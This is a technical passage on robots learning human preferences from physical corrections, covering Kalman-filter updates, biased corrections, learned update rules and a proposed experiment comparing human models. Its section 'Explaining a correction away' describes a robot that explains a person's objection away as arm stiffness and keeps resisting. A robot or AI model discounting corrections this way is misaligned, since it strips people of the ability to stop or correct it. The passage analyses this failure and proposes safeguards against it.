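In the simplest case, where one weight maps directly onto one feature, K is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the robot's estimate and N is the variance of the noise. If P is 4 and N is 1, K is 0.8. After one correction, P falls to 0.8, so the next K is 0.44. In a direction where the person is less steady and N is 12, the first K would be 0.25. A motor model could supply N for each direction and force, which would give the robot much of the benefit of modelling noise without simulating the whole movement.

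The filter assumes that errors average zero. When they don't, its estimate can settle on the wrong value even as its uncertainty shrinks. Suppose a resting arm makes every correction point to a target one centimetre too low. With the same starting values, the robot's estimate after ten corrections is about 0.98 centimetres too low, with a standard deviation of only 0.31 centimetres. Effort has a similar effect, because the filter assumes people intend to show the robot the best path.

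Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only in simulation. Their simulated people moved one point of the path at a time, always the one furthest from where they wanted it. The filter still learned faster than the usual rule, even though the researchers matched that rule's learning rate to the filter's average gain at each step. The usual rule lacked a separate gain for each weight. The researchers call these people biased, but they mean biased in which point they correct, not by a steady pull like that of a heavy arm. The filter also estimates its own uncertainty, which lets the robot act cautiously. If the robot isn't sure whether the person minds coffee over the table, it can avoid the table.

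**Training the learning rule.** Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, ask when a correction brings the robot's estimate closer to the truth. Write e for the gap between the true weights and the estimate, and g for the direction and size of the update before the learning rate α multiplies it. The gap shrinks if

$$\alpha\,\lVert g\rVert^2 < 2\, e\cdot g$$

If a single weight is 3 too low, any increase of less than 6 brings it closer to the correct value. A person can therefore push too hard and still teach the robot something, as long as the new weight overshoots by less than the original error.

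Before the robot interacts with anyone, a neural network learns to adjust the update so that this condition holds for as many simulated pushes as possible. The designer chooses the simulated people's random noise and constant bias. Mehta and colleagues report that, in simulations and a user study, this method's estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method can work with any human model, so a designer could replace the simple noise with a simulated arm that tires, stops short and rests its weight on the robot. The slow calculations would then also take place before the interaction.

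But the trained rule depends on the designer's guesses about people, including which preferences are likely. If nearly all the simulated people either avoid the laptop or ignore it, the robot will tend to interpret an unusual request as one of those two. The simulated people also start from the push that would best correct the robot's estimate, whereas a real person probably just moves the mug.

**Assuming fewer options.** People sometimes fail to show what they want because they can't. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe someone who spills some coffee while carrying it by joystick, despite doing their best. A robot that thinks this person could have kept the cup upright concludes that they like spilling. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person is perfectly rational, overestimating their options can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while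 underestimating them means that, at worst, the robot learns nothing.

Their robot therefore compares what the person did only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisier versions or ones that need fewer commands. In a study where ten students used a joystick, the robot learned rewards more accurately this way than when it assumed that people could make any movement. If someone reaches as far as they can and lowers the mug by 8 centimetres, the robot would compare that push only with shorter ones. It could then conclude that lower is better without assuming that 8 centimetres was the goal. But if the person did want 8 centimetres, the robot would have no reason to stop before the table.

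### Explaining a correction away

A more detailed human model can make a robot less responsive to corrections, because each added cause of a push is another way the robot could explain the push without revising its estimate of what the person wants. The extreme case is the explanation with no goal in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, where a robot that attributes the whole push to the person's arm learns nothing about what the person wants.

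A robot using an ordinary model of limb impedance could mistake an objection for arm stiffness. Suppose a person grips the robot to stop it, and the robot carries their hand 5 centimetres further. A relaxed arm with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre would resist with 5 newtons. If the robot measures 20 newtons, it should conclude that the person is objecting. But if it can also adjust its estimate of the arm's stiffness, it can settle on 400 newtons per metre and attribute the whole force to stiffness. Stronger resistance would then only raise the stiffness estimate.

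Calibration helps because a robot that has measured the arm's stiffness can't choose whatever value fits its plan. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since people also stiffen their arms on purpose and the robot has to allow for that. Simpler models have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a robot with β near zero or very low situational confidence also ignores what people do.

Stopping and yielding don't have to depend on inference. Under impedance control, the arm gives way to a force regardless of what the robot infers about its cause. A designer can also make the arm stop when the force exceeds a set limit or when someone presses a button, and keep the learning program from changing those rules. A wrong model of the person then can't make the robot resist their push.

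A robot that treats a person's pushes as noise can return to its old path when they let go. A designer could limit this, for example by having the robot keep the corrected height after a second push in the same direction until someone tells it otherwise. The robot would sometimes follow an accidental push, but a person could correct that mistake more easily than they could correct a robot that ignores their pushes.

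### An experiment that could decide between the models

To compare the models fairly, researchers would have to know what people want and measure their arms separately. The experiment could have three parts.

In the first, each participant would push against the robot with different forces, in different directions and postures, and the robot would gently move their relaxed arm. This would measure noise, strength and limb impedance without involving any preference about the mug.

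In the second, the robot would carry the mug on a wrong path, and participants would correct it towards a height and sideways position assigned by the researchers. The researchers would not give these goals to the models they were testing. In some trials, people would instead choose their own goal and indicate it by moving the mug with a dial, which takes no effort. These trials would show whether the results also hold for goals that people actually have.

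Changing the person's posture gives the clearest test between the two models. Suppose a person wants the mug 12 centimetres lower, with w at 2 and c at 1 when their elbow is bent. If straightening the arm raises c to 2.5, as in the earlier calculation that ignored the arm's weight, a motor model predicts that the push will shrink from 8 centimetres to about 5.3. The standard Boltzmann model predicts 8 centimetres in both postures if the person holds the same point on the robot, because the torques at the robot's joints don't change. If the push does shrink, a robot that had learned to multiply pushes by 1.5 would infer that the person wanted the mug 8 centimetres lower instead of 12. If one person's pushes had a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, about nine pushes in each posture would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether scatter grows with force could take hundreds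 of pushes.

The researchers would then fit at least four models to the same data:

- the standard Boltzmann model, with β fitted to each person
- a Boltzmann model that penalises effort at the person's joints
- a motor-control model with noise and delay, using the measurements from the first part
- a Kalman filter whose noise comes from those measurements

The Boltzmann model with a better effort penalty is an important comparison for the motor-control model. If it performs as well, the motor-control model's improvement over the original Boltzmann model comes from measuring effort in the right place, and a robot doesn't need the rest of the motor-control model.

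In the third part, the same people would return on another day, and the researchers would use the new corrections only for testing. Some sessions would use a stiffer robot, another posture or a different task, and some would follow tiring exercise. Each model would have to predict the new pushes and infer the goals behind them. The researchers should report both results, because a model can reproduce movements almost perfectly while getting the effort weight wrong by 41%, as Karg and colleagues found in simulation. They should also compare the models person by person, since hundreds of pushes from a few people are weak evidence of how others push.

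The motor-control model is of little use for reward inference if it predicts pushes better but infers goals no more accurately. If it infers goals better only in the posture and on the robot used for calibration, people would have to recalibrate it whenever they sat differently or switched robots.
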